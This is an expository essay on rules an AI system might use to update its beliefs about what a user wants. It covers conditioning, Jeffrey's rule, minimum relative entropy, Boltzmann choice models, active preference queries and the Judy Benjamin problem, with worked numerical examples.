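# How an AI should update on constraints about what people want

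## Observations, constraints and the rules for updating on them

When an AI system learning what a person wants receives information that rules out possibilities, the standard way to update its beliefs is Bayesian conditioning. Other information, such as a stated average or stated odds, only constrains the probabilities. There are several proposed rules for updating on such constraints, and they can lead to different beliefs from the same statement.

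Suppose an assistant does not know whether a user wants short, medium or long answers, coded as 1, 2 and 3. It starts with a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) of 1/3 in each length. These starting credences are its prior, and its credences after taking in new information are its posterior. If the user says she did not want a short answer, her remark is an observation. It picks out an event, a set of possibilities that is either true or false, so the assistant can rule out "short" and assign 1/2 to each of the other lengths.

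Suppose the assistant hears instead that "the average length she wants is 2.5". None of the three possible lengths is 2.5, and the statement rules none of them out. It is a constraint, a condition that a probability distribution must satisfy. Yu (2025), in *Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Conditioning Under Extended Space*, makes the same distinction with a die, where "the number rolled was odd" is an event among the six outcomes but "the expectation of a roll is 5" is not.

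An average of 2.5 allows a range of credences. If the credence in "short" is t, the credence in "long" must be t + 0.5 and the credence in "medium" must be 0.5 − 2t, so t can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. At t = 0, the credences in "short", "medium" and "long" are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the same as after the assistant hears that she did not want a short answer. At t = 0.25, they are 0.25, 0 and 0.75. The constraint therefore allows the assistant to rule out short answers even if nobody has said that she doesn't want one.

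### What a constraint restricts

The sentence about the average can refer to the user's true preference, the assistant's credences, or somebody's behaviour, and the sensible response is different for each.

The user may want brief replies to some questions and long replies to others, with an average of 2.5 over all her questions. In that case, "the average is 2.5" is a fact about her, and an assistant whose list of possibilities includes the mixtures she might want can treat it as an event and condition on it in the ordinary way. The list in the example contains only three fixed lengths, not mixtures.

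A constraint can instead apply to credences. For example, the user may want one fixed length, which the assistant is still unsure about, and a developer may tell the assistant to hold beliefs under which the expected length is 2.5. Much of the philosophical literature reads constraints this way. In *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, Van Fraassen (1981) treats experience as placing a constraint on what the posterior should be. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2025) give a medical example in which an AI tool reports that 80% of similar patients improved at least partly. The current patient may have no, partial or complete improvement, and the report does not correspond to any set of these outcomes. Dominiak and colleagues represent it as the set of all distributions that give at least partial improvement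 a probability of 0.8.

Their basic model assumes that the listener trusts the source completely. For a less trusted source, they average the prior with the fully adjusted credences, using a fixed weight. They report that in an experiment where people received AI recommendations, this weighted rule captured about 91% of the predictable variation in the answers, compared with 42% for a generalised form of Bayes's rule. This is evidence of how people respond to such statements, but it doesn't show whether a machine should respond the same way.

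Finally, the 2.5 may be about behaviour. "Make your answers average 2.5" is an instruction about outputs, and the assistant could follow it while certain that the user prefers long answers. "The answers she picked last month averaged 2.5" describes what she did. That record does not translate directly into a constraint on credences, because a sample average is not an expectation. A comment under the LessWrong post *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which in effect adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After three successes in four trials, the rule puts the chance of another success at 4/6, close but not equal to the observed 3/4.

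### Conditioning and Jeffrey conditioning

Conditioning on an event E rules out whatever E excludes and rescales the rest, so that the new credence in A is P(A and E)/P(E). Evidence often favours some hypotheses without excluding any. In that case the learner weights each hypothesis s by its likelihood f(x|s), the probability of the evidence x if s is true:

q(s) = p(s) f(x|s) / P(x), where P(x) = Σ p(s) f(x|s)

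Suppose the assistant shows the user a medium-length sample and she presses a "tell me more" button. The assistant thinks she would press it with probability 0.1 if she wants short answers, 0.3 if medium and 0.8 if long. The overall probability of a press, P(x), is then 0.4, and the posterior credences are 0.083, 0.25 and 0.667. The assistant is still conditioning on an event, but the possibilities now pair every preference with every way she might react. It needs the likelihoods to spread its belief over those pairs.

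Other experiences shift belief without making anything certain. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example was an observation by candlelight. For the assistant it might be a garbled voice message that leaves it 0.9 confident that the user does not want short answers. Jeffrey conditioning takes new probabilities α_k for the members U_k of a partition (a set of exclusive and exhaustive events) and keeps the old proportions inside each one:

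q(A) = Σ α_k P(A | U_k)

The assistant moves to 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. If it had started from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it would have moved to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, because the update keeps the two-to-one ratio of medium to long. Ordinary conditioning is the case where one α_k equals 1.

From credences of 1/3 each, conditioning on events among the three lengths can only produce even splits over the lengths that remain possible. Voorbraak (2013) points out in *Probabilistic Belief Change* that Jeffrey conditioning can turn a uniform prior into any distribution, if the learner supplies the right probabilities. But the learner needs a new probability for every member of some partition, and the average of 2.5 doesn't provide any.

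### Maximum entropy and minimum relative entropy

The Shannon entropy of a distribution, H(q) = −Σ q_i log q_i, measures how spread out it is and is greatest when all possibilities are equally probable. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics* that someone with partial knowledge should adopt the distribution with the greatest entropy among those that meet the known constraints. He called this the least biased estimate possible on the given information.

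Maximum entropy makes no mention of a prior. Minimum relative entropy updating does. Relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new distribution q departs from a prior p:

D(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i)

The relative entropy of q to p is zero when q equals p, positive otherwise, and infinite if q gives weight to something that p had ruled out. The learner moves to the distribution that meets the constraint and has the least relative entropy to the prior. Grünwald and Halpern note in *Updating Probabilities* that exactly one distribution achieves the minimum when the set of permitted distributions includes its boundary and any blend of two permitted distributions is also permitted. A constraint that states an average always gives a set of this kind.

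For an average the answer has a simple form. Write f_i for the number attached to possibility i (here its length) and c for the stated average. The task is to minimise D(q‖p) while keeping Σ q_i f_i = c and Σ q_i = 1. Lagrange's method attaches a multiplier to each condition, λ to the average and μ to the total, and sets the derivative with respect to each q_i to zero:

log(q_i/p_i) + 1 − λ f_i − μ = 0

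Solving for q_i, and choosing μ so that the credences sum to 1, gives

q_i = p_i exp(λ f_i)/Z, where Z = Σ p_j exp(λ f_j)

Relative entropy is convex in q, so this stationary point is the minimum. Raising λ steadily raises the average of the f_i under q, so for each c strictly between the smallest and the largest f_i, exactly one value of λ satisfies the constraint. If c equals the average under the prior, λ is zero and q equals the prior.

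In the example the prior is uniform, so with x = exp(λ) the three posterior credences stand in the ratio 1 : x : x². Setting their average to 2.5 gives x² − x − 3 = 0, whose positive root is (1 + √13)/2, about 2.303. Each step up in length multiplies the credence by that factor, and λ is about 0.834. The posterior is 0.116 for short, 0.268 for medium and 0.616 for long. Compared with the two extreme distributions that also average 2.5, it sits much closer to the prior (the figures use natural logarithms):

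| Short | Medium | Long | Relative entropy to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.405 |
| 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.197 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.536 |

The assistant could also keep a set of distributions instead of choosing one. Voorbraak describes an operation called constraining, in which a learner with a set of distributions discards those that violate the new information. An assistant that began with every distribution over the three lengths would end with credences of 0 to 0.25 for short, 0 to 0.5 for medium, and 0.5 to 0.75 for long. Voorbraak regards constraining as reducing ignorance, whereas conditioning mainly reduces uncertainty. An assistant that needs a single credence for each length would still have to choose one distribution from the set.

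### How the rules fit together

The exponential formula contains the other rules as special cases. If the constraint fixes the probability of each member U_k of a partition, each U_k has its own multiplier λ_k, and the formula multiplies the prior probability of every possibility in U_k by the same factor, exp(λ_k)/Z. This preserves the proportions within U_k, so the result is Jeffrey conditioning. If the constraint makes one event certain, possibilities outside the event get probability zero and those inside keep their proportions, which is ordinary conditioning. If the prior is uniform over n possibilities, D(q‖p) equals log n − H(q), so minimizing relative entropy is the same as maximizing entropy.

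Van Fraassen observes that certainties, partition probabilities, conditional probabilities and odds can all be written as expectations, so one formula covers every kind of constraint on his list. For example, "If she does not want short answers, the odds are 3:1 that she wants long ones" means that a quantity worth 1 if she wants long answers, 0 if she wants medium ones and 0.75 if she wants short ones has an expectation of 0.75.

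Van Fraassen gives three reasons for minimising relative entropy: it agrees with conditioning, it agrees with Jeffrey's rule, and it adds no arbitrary assumptions, provided that relative entropy measures information. *A resolution of the Borel-Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (2025) likewise treats Bayes's rule as a special case of that principle wherever conditioning is unambiguous.

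Agreement with conditioning and Jeffrey's rule supports relative entropy less than it seems to. Dominiak and colleagues prove that every f-divergence, a broad family of distance measures, gives the same answer as Jeffrey's rule when the constraint is the probability of an event. The f-divergences also agree on intervals. A learner told that the probability of "not short" lies between 0.8 and 0.9 moves from 2/3 to 0.8 under any of them. But they can give different answers when the constraint is an average. If the assistant swaps the prior and the posterior in the formula, so that it minimises Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i), it ends at 0.137, 0.226 and 0.637. This swapped version also reproduces conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, so agreement with those two rules is no reason to prefer relative entropy to it.

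The swapped version has an attraction of its own. Within the family, Dominiak and colleagues show, it alone responds to "A is at least so many times as likely as B" without changing the combined credence in everything else. (They give the name Kullback–Leibler divergence to this version, so their result is no argument for the usual direction.)

*Generalizing Jeffrey Conditionalization* (2013) argues that the match between Jeffrey's rule and minimum relative entropy is a coincidence. In its counterexample, the information sets lower limits on probabilities. The paper argues that a natural extension of Jeffrey's reasoning gives the correct posterior here, while minimum relative entropy gives a different one. The case for relative entropy has to rest on arguments other than this match, some axiomatic and some about averages over large samples.

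### Bayes's rule as a minimisation

Relative entropy also appears inside Bayes's rule itself. Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, shows that the Bayesian posterior is the unique distribution q that minimises

D(q‖p) − Σ q(s) log f(x|s)

The first term penalises distance from the prior. The second, the expected log-likelihood, favours a q that gives more probability to hypotheses under which the evidence was probable. Combining the logarithms shows that the expression equals the relative entropy of q to the Bayesian posterior, minus log P(x). Since log P(x) does not depend on q, and the relative entropy reaches its minimum of zero only when q is the posterior, minimising the expression gives Bayes's rule.

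With the "tell me more" button, the expression equals 1.243 if the assistant keeps its prior, 1.322 if it becomes certain that the user wants long answers, and 0.916 if it adopts the Bayesian posterior. Strzalecki also considers giving the evidence a weight other than 1, which raises each likelihood to that power. A weight of 0.5 would give the assistant probabilities of 0.180, 0.311 and 0.509. Some statisticians recommend weights below 1 to protect against a faulty model of the evidence.

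Bayes's formula is a special case of the exponential solution, with the log-likelihood in place of f_i and λ set to 1. Dominiak and colleagues prove that, for every distance in their family and every message, some constraint on an expectation leads to the Bayesian posterior. For the button, and for relative entropy in its usual direction, the constraint is that the expected log-likelihood equals −0.642. The assistant can calculate that number only because it already has a probability for the button press under each hypothesis, so it still has to model how the user reacts even when it updates on a constraint.

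### When the constraint is not an event

The assistant has no such probabilities for the sentence about the average, because it never considered how likely it was to hear "2.5" from a user who wants short answers. It can either apply minimum relative entropy to its three existing possibilities, or expand the list so that hearing the sentence is an event it can condition on.

Lengthening the list calls for choices that the sentence does not supply. Suppose the assistant supposes that the user wants a mixture, and considers five:

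| Mixture (short, medium, long) | Average | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3/4, 0, 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2/3 |
| 1/4, 0, 3/4 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 1/3 |

Before the message, this assistant again gives each length a probability of 1/3 for the next question. After the message, it gives short 0.083, medium 0.333 and long 0.583. The mean length is then 2.5, but the probabilities differ from the 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616 given by minimum relative entropy. Another set of mixtures could start from the same probabilities of 1/3 and lead to different ones after the message.

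Yu points out that there are infinitely many ways to extend a space of possibilities, and that it is unclear whether any one of them is preferable. Dominiak and colleagues prove that if an updating rule responds to an event by lowering the credence of every possibility outside it and of none inside it, then some assignment of probabilities to messages makes that rule a case of Bayesian conditioning. So an assistant that decides to "just condition" on the average has not yet settled what it will believe. It still needs a reason to choose a particular extended space and probabilities over it, or a reason to keep the original space and minimise relative entropy.

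## Choices between two options as limits on a reward function

A choice between two concrete options is easier to learn from than a stated average. Suppose the assistant models what the user wants with a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Her choice of one option over the other then rules out some reward functions. The choice is an event, so conditioning on it and minimizing relative entropy give the same update.

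Take an assistant that orders deliveries for a user who cares about speed and price. It scores each delivery from 0 to 1 on both, with a higher price score for a cheaper delivery, and assumes that her reward is w × speed + (1 − w) × price. It starts with w uniform between 0 and 1. Delivery A scores 0.8 on speed and 0.3 on price, and delivery B scores 0.4 and 0.6:

R(A) = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.5w

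R(B) = 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w) = 0.6 − 0.2w

A is at least as good as B when 0.7w ≥ 0.3, or w ≥ 3/7. If she prefers A and the assistant fully trusts her answer, it rules out every weight below 3/7 and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Its expected value of w rises from 0.5 to 0.714.

The same thing happens with more features. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward as w·Φ, where w is now a list of weights and Φ lists an option's features. Preferring A to B then means that w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0. The weights that satisfy this form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. A comparison only restricts the weights on features that differ between the options. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of two robot paths that both reach the goal, one of which crosses a rug. If a person picks the path around the rug,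 the robot can rule out reward functions that favour the rug, but it learns nothing about the goal. If the reward is not linear, the choice is still an event, though the boundary may be curved.

A similar-sounding constraint on credences would have a very different effect. Suppose a developer tells the assistant to hold beliefs under which A's expected reward is at least B's. The uniform prior already satisfies this constraint, since it gives A an expected reward of 0.55 and B 0.5, so minimizing relative entropy leaves the prior unchanged. The expected weight stays at 0.5, whereas the constraint "she prefers A" raises it to 0.714.

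If the assistant is only 0.9 confident that she prefers A (perhaps it heard her answer over a bad line), it can use Jeffrey conditioning. It assigns probability 0.9 to weights above 3/7, where the mean is 0.714, and 0.1 to those below, where the mean is 0.214. The new expected weight is 0.9 × 0.714 + 0.1 × 0.214, or about 0.664. Minimizing relative entropy gives the same result.

### Allowing for mistakes

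People also misjudge options, and a hard cut handles this badly. Suppose the user's true weight w is 0.4 and she picks A by mistake. The assistant gives 0.4 a probability of zero, and no later answer can raise it. If her next choice implies that w is below 0.42, no weights remain and conditioning is undefined.

Most work on learning from comparisons therefore replaces the cut with a likelihood. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, known for two options as the logit or Bradley–Terry model:

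P(she picks A | w) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the likelihood becomes the hard cut again. The same formula, called the logit model, can also follow if she perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever seems larger. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this happens when the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. Normally distributed errors give the similar probit model, which *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses to learn which vibrations people like.

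With β = 10, a user picks A 96% of the time if w = 0.9, 54% if w = 0.45, and still 45% if w = 0.4. The right β depends on the scale of the scores. With β = 1, even a user who cared only about speed would pick A just 60% of the time.

This model is easy to confuse with assigning 0.9 to the half-space. It also differs from assuming that she answers correctly nine times in ten however close the options are:

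| How the assistant treats "I prefer A" | Credence that w ≥ 3/7 | Expected w |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.571 | 0.5 |
| Certainly correct | 1 | 0.714 |
| Jeffrey conditioning with 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.664 |
| Correct nine times in ten | 0.923 | 0.676 |
| Boltzmann model, β = 10 | 0.838 | 0.668 |

Jeffrey conditioning sets the assistant's final credence to 0.9, whereas the fourth row treats 0.9 as the strength of the evidence and combines it with a prior that already leaned towards A. If the user gives the same answer again and her errors are independent, the credence in the fourth row rises to 0.991, but a second Jeffrey update leaves the credence at 0.9.

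Both of those methods preserve the prior's relative probabilities for weights on the same side of 3/7, but the Boltzmann model changes them. The weights w = 1 and w = 0.45 both favour A and were equally probable under the prior, but after her answer w = 1 is 1.8 times as probable as w = 0.45. A user who strongly favours speed is more likely to pick A, so her choice is evidence of a strong preference as well as of its direction.

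Maximum entropy can also yield the Boltzmann formula, but as a model of the user's behaviour rather than a rule for the assistant's beliefs. Jeon and colleagues consider a person whose choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. The Boltzmann model has the greatest entropy of all patterns of choice with that shortfall, and the size of the shortfall determines β. This justifies the formula for one reward function at a time. Using the same β for every w is a further assumption, because it implies different average shortfalls for different users. With β = 10, a user with w = 0.8 loses an average of 0.018 in reward by choosing imperfectly between A and B, while a user with w = 1 loses 0.007.

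The Boltzmann model can also lead an AI to wrong conclusions about what people want. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will look like an imperfectly rational chooser, because she may answer differently each time. If her answers split evenly, an AI using the Boltzmann model will infer that she considers the two options about equally good, even though she finds them incomparable.

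### Choosing the next question

An assistant that keeps a distribution over reward functions can also work out which comparison to ask about next. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) did this for decisions about prenatal testing in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. They started with a prior over a woman's utilities (the values she places on outcomes), learned from other women. Each question offered her a choice between an outcome for certain and a gamble with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. With the worst outcome's utility set to 0 and the best's set to 1, her answer showed whether the certain outcome's utility was above or below p, and the program conditioned on that.

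The program chose the question with the greatest expected improvement to its recommendation, and stopped when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation was small enough. Chajewska and colleagues had utility functions from 51 pregnant women. They repeatedly learned the prior from four fifths of these and tested the program on the rest. The model had 108 outcomes, but the program needed only 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, or 5.9 to 9.0 with a stricter stopping threshold. Each answer ruled out every utility function inconsistent with it, even though answers can be wrong. People make most errors near the point of indifference, but the program's questions usually fell well away from that point.

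Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) applied a similar approach to robots in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. Their system generated pairs of driving manoeuvres and asked people which they preferred. It looked for the pair whose answer would remove the most volume from the set of possible reward functions. In simulation, it learned faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

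With a noisy likelihood, though, volume removal can favour useless questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that showing the person the same option twice achieves the highest possible score. The robot cannot predict the answer, so it expects to eliminate half of its probability, but the answer tells it nothing. Near-identical options cause the same problem. A robot unsure how fast to move might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which few people could answer reliably.

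Bıyık and colleagues use expected information gain instead. This is the expected fall in the entropy of the robot's beliefs about w, and it can be rewritten as

gain = H(answer) − E_w[H(answer | w)]

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew her weights, which comes from her own difficulty in choosing. A good question is hard for the robot to predict and easy for the person to answer. For the delivery assistant with its uniform prior and β = 10, the two criteria compare as follows:

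| Options (speed, price) | Volume-removal score | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A and an exact copy of A | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) | 0.5 | 0.056 |
| A and B | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.763 |

Volume removal ranks the useless question above the choice between A and B, while information gain ranks it last. Information gain also provides a stopping rule. If each question carries a penalty in the same units, the robot should stop when no question's expected gain exceeds its penalty. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports user studies in which each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method, and the robot learned faster from those chosen by information gain.

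The ranking can be wrong if the likelihood behind it is wrong. Under the Boltzmann model, very different options tend to be easy to compare, so the choice between the all-speed and all-price deliveries ranks first. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people give unreliable answers when options are entirely dissimilar as well as when they are nearly identical, and they build a response model that includes both effects. An assistant using such a model might prefer a less extreme pair.

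Other recent work changes which options the system can show or what it tries to learn. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) have a robot generate hypothetical surroundings, such as a route over gravel instead of grass, because the options available in one place may not reveal a preference that matters elsewhere. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) picks comparisons for clinicians by how much the answers should reveal about a treatment's effect, so questions about preferences unrelated to that effect have little value. Chajewska and colleagues similarly asked only about what the decision required.

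An experiment by Merker, Walker and Bobu (*Asking Smarter Questions*, October 2026) shows how much the prior matters when a robot asks few questions. They simulated a robot arm carrying either a utensil past a stove and a person or a cup of coffee past a laptop and a person. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distracting objects. The robot first saw ten demonstrations from a simulated teacher who had neglected some of the features, then asked comparison questions.

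The standard method updates on the demonstrations and uses the result as the prior for the questions. If the teacher ignored the arm's distance from the person, the robot can start with a mistaken belief about that feature and use its early questions to correct it. Merker and colleagues kept the beliefs about well-taught features, made the prior flat for neglected ones, and concentrated it near zero for features that a language model classified as irrelevant. With few questions, this prior did up to 30.8% better than the standard method. Resetting a belief in this way corrects the likelihood's mistaken assumption that the teacher was attending to everything, rather than updating on new evidence.

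The robot could also tell the person which features to concentrate on. In the simulations, the person then ignored all the others, as the robot's likelihood assumed, so the simulations could not show whether real people would do the same. A separate user study found that the new prior and the explanations each significantly improved what the robot learned, and that each worked better with the other.

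### Other feedback as choices

People also correct robots, switch them off and give them instructions. Jeon and colleagues treat all of these as reward-rational choices, in which the person picks from a set of options approximately according to reward, even if nobody listed the options. To interpret feedback, the designer specifies what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each alternative corresponds to. The Boltzmann formula then gives the likelihood of the feedback.

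Someone who switches a robot off, for example, is choosing for it to stop where it is rather than carry on. When people praise or punish a robot, they compare what it did with what they expected. A person who pushes a robot's arm to correct it is choosing the resulting movement over those that other pushes would have produced.

An instruction corresponds to a set of behaviours. Suppose a third delivery, C, scores 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on price, and the user can ask for "something fast", which fits A and C, or "something cheap", which fits only B. Jeon and colleagues value an instruction by the average reward of the behaviours that fit it. "Fast" averages 0.85 on speed and 0.2 on price, while "cheap" scores 0.4 and 0.6. A perfectly reliable user therefore says "fast" when 0.85w + 0.2(1 − w) ≥ 0.4w + 0.6(1 − w), or w ≥ 0.471. This condition averages over deliveries, not over the assistant's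 credences. Each value of w either satisfies it or does not, so it is still an event.

If the pieces of feedback are independent given the reward function, the robot can multiply their likelihoods. It can also use information gain to decide which kind of feedback to request. In simulated grid worlds, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were most useful at first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

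The weakness of this approach is that the robot usually has to guess the set of options, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to worse conclusions about the reward. Listing the same option twice also changes the Boltzmann probabilities. A person's decision to give one kind of feedback rather than another may be informative too.

### Choosing a single utility function

All these methods keep a distribution over reward functions, whereas Abbas (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, uses a person's choices to select a single utility function. He scales utility so that the worst outcome has value 0 and the best has value 1. The increases in utility from each outcome to the next better one are then non-negative and sum to 1, like probabilities, so they have an entropy. Abbas picks the increases with the greatest entropy that fit the person's known preferences. If he knows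 only the person's ranking of the outcomes, he makes all the increases equal.

A person ranks three outcomes, with utility 0 for the worst, 1 for the best and an unknown u for the middle one. The steps between them are u and 1 − u, and the ranking alone gives u = 0.5. If she then chooses the middle outcome for certain over a gamble with a 3/7 chance of the best outcome and a 4/7 chance of the worst, her choice implies that u ≥ 3/7. Abbas's method keeps u at 0.5 because that value already satisfies the constraint. A learner with a uniform prior over u would condition on the choice and raise the expected value of u from 0.5 to 0.714.

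If she also turns down a gamble with a 0.6 chance of the best outcome, Abbas's method moves u to exactly 0.6, where she would be indifferent between the gamble and the alternative. The conditioning learner moves u to 0.8. Maximum entropy utility changes its estimate only when a choice conflicts with it, and only by the smallest amount that removes the conflict.

Abbas aims to avoid assuming anything that the person's choices do not support, such as an aversion to risk. Abbas also shows that, when only the ranking is known, equal steps are the uniformly weighted average of all the utility functions that fit it. Chajewska and colleagues point out that the best decision under uncertainty about someone's utilities depends only on their average, so a single function is enough for a decision if it is the average one. In the example, the maximum entropy function is no longer the average after her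 first choice. Offered the 0.6 gamble on her behalf, an assistant using the maximum entropy value, u = 0.5, would accept it, while one using the average, 0.714, would keep the middle outcome. An assistant with only a single function also cannot measure its own uncertainty, which it must do to calculate information gain.

Developers of language models also often settle on a single function, but they choose it by maximum likelihood. Zeng and colleagues describe the standard method, which fits a reward model to people's comparisons using the logit formula. After one choice of A over B, maximum likelihood would set the delivery assistant's w to 1, because users who care only about speed are the most likely to pick A. The Bayesian average of w with β = 10 is 0.668.

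## The Judy Benjamin problem

A choice between two deliveries is evidence against some reward functions. A remark such as "if she cares most about price, the odds are 3:1 that she accepts late delivery" rules out nothing, and updating on it by minimizing relative entropy gives a result that many philosophers find hard to accept. Van Fraassen raised this problem in 1981 with a story that continues the plot of the film *Private Benjamin*.

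Private Judy Benjamin and her patrol get lost during war games. Half of the territory belongs to the Red Army and half to her own Blue Army, and each half is divided into a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. Judy gives each of the four quadrants a credence of 1/4. She then radios a duty officer, who does not know whether she is in Red territory but says that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Headquarters area. The radio then fails. How confident should Judy now be that she is in Blue territory?

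Benjamin cannot condition on what the officer told her, because no set of quadrants corresponds to "the odds are 3:1 if you are in Red", and all four remain possible. Jeffrey conditioning requires a new probability for each part of a partition. The obvious partition is Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and Blue, but the message gives only the ratio between the first two.

Judy can't account for the message by applying Jeffrey conditioning to the material conditional, the claim that she is either in Blue or in Red Headquarters. That claim covers three of the four quadrants, so she already gives it 3/4. Setting it to 3/4 would change nothing and would leave the odds within Red even. Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) make the opposite complaint in *Learning From Conditionals*. Judy would learn nothing new from a message that the odds are even, yet setting the material conditional to 1/2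 would raise her credence in Red from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Why Blue rises

Minimum relative entropy does give an answer. Let r be Judy's new credence in Red. The message does not concern the two Blue quadrants, so they stay equally probable, and the relative entropy of her new credences to her old ones is

D(q‖p) = r log(r/0.5) + (1 − r) log((1 − r)/0.5) + r·d

where d is the relative entropy of the new split within Red, (3/4, 1/4), to the old split, (1/2, 1/2):

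d = 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5 ≈ 0.131

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives log(r/(1 − r)) + d = 0. The odds of Red to Blue are therefore exp(−d), or about 0.877. Judy ends with probabilities of 0.351 for Red Headquarters, 0.117 for Red Second Company and 0.533 for Blue, so she is now more confident that she is in friendly territory.

The last term of the formula explains why. Changing the odds within Red adds d for each unit of credence that Judy leaves in Red, so she can reduce the total by moving some credence to Blue. The relative entropy falls only from 0.0654, if Red stays at 1/2, to 0.0633 at the minimum, but the rule requires even a small reduction. Since d is positive for all odds other than 1:1, any such odds raise Blue, and 1:3 would raise it by exactly as much as 3:1. Judy can therefore foresee the rise before the officer has given any odds, which is incoherent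 for someone who updates by conditioning.

Van Fraassen jokes that Judy seems to be indulging in wishful thinking, because the more likely it is that she is at the enemy headquarters if she is in Red, the more confident she becomes that she is safe.

The delivery assistant would reason in the same way. Suppose it is unsure whether a user cares most about price or speed, and whether she accepts late delivery, so it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 1/4. It is then told that if she cares most about price, the odds are 3:1 that she accepts late delivery. Its credence that she cares most about price falls from 0.5 to 0.467, although it was told only how likely she is to accept late delivery if price matters most to her.

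One drop of that size might not matter, but repeated drops add up. Suppose the assistant initially treats ten traits as independent and gives each even odds. It then hears ten such remarks about price-minded users, each giving 3:1 odds on a different trait. Each remark multiplies the odds of "price" to "speed" by 0.877, so after ten, its credence that she cares most about price has fallen from 0.5 to 0.213. Ten equally informative remarks about speed-minded users would bring it back to 0.5. A developer who describes one kind of user in detail and the other briefly would therefore make the assistant doubt that it is dealing with the first kind.

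The competing intuition is that Judy's credence in Blue should stay at 1/2, because the officer only told her what to expect if she is in Red. Eva and colleagues express this as three requirements: the new odds within Red must hold, her other conditional credences must not change, and her credence in Red must not change. Only one distribution meets all three. It assigns 0.375 to Red Headquarters, 0.125 to Red Second Company and 0.25 to each Blue quadrant.

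### Williams's limiting case

Peter Williams, who had defended minimum relative entropy the year before, replied to Van Fraassen in correspondence. If Judy becomes certain that being in Red means being in Headquarters, she can rule out Red Second Company. Ordinary conditioning then leaves three equally probable quadrants, two of them Blue, so her credence in Blue is 2/3. Under minimum relative entropy, her credence in Blue approaches 2/3 smoothly as the odds rise, reaching 0.578 at 7:1 and 0.654 at 99:1. A rule that keeps it at 1/2 for all odds short of certainty has to jump to 2/3 at certainty. Van Fraassen added this argument to his paper in a footnote, and thought it might be the start of a justification for minimum relative entropy if continuity could be well motivated.

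The argument assumes that becoming certain of the conditional only rules out a quadrant. Whether that is right depends on how the officer knows the conditional. If a patrol has searched the whole Red Second Company area and found nobody, Judy should rule out that quadrant and raise her credence in Blue to 2/3. Now suppose the officer has instead learned that Red headquarters has taken over the Second Company area. It is again certain that she is in the Headquarters area if she is in Red, but this is not evidence about which army's territory she is in. She should move her credence in Red Second Company to Red Headquarters and leave Blue at 1/2.

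A better-known example has the same structure. Sarah and Marian plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset, and Sarah assumes they can sit indoors if it rains. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the indoor area if it rains, so she tells Sarah that they can't have their drinks at the hotel if it rains. This should not make Sarah think rain is less likely. Yet conditioning on the material conditional lowers the probability of rain, because it rules out the cases where it rains and they have their drinks at the hotel.

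Eva and colleagues reply that Sarah also learns a second thing, which she considers independent of the weather: something will keep them from sitting indoors if it rains. If she conditions on that as well, her credence in rain does not change. This is a reasonable account of the example, but it weakens Williams's argument, because it allows someone to learn a conditional with certainty without changing their credence in its antecedent (the "if" part). Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, defends a general version of the point, that two statements true in exactly the same worlds may call for different updates if different facts make them true.

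The search story doesn't support the figure of 0.533 either. Suppose the patrol had a two-thirds chance of finding Judy if she was in Red Second Company, and did not find her. The odds within Red are then exactly 3:1, and conditioning on the failed search gives Blue a probability of 0.6.

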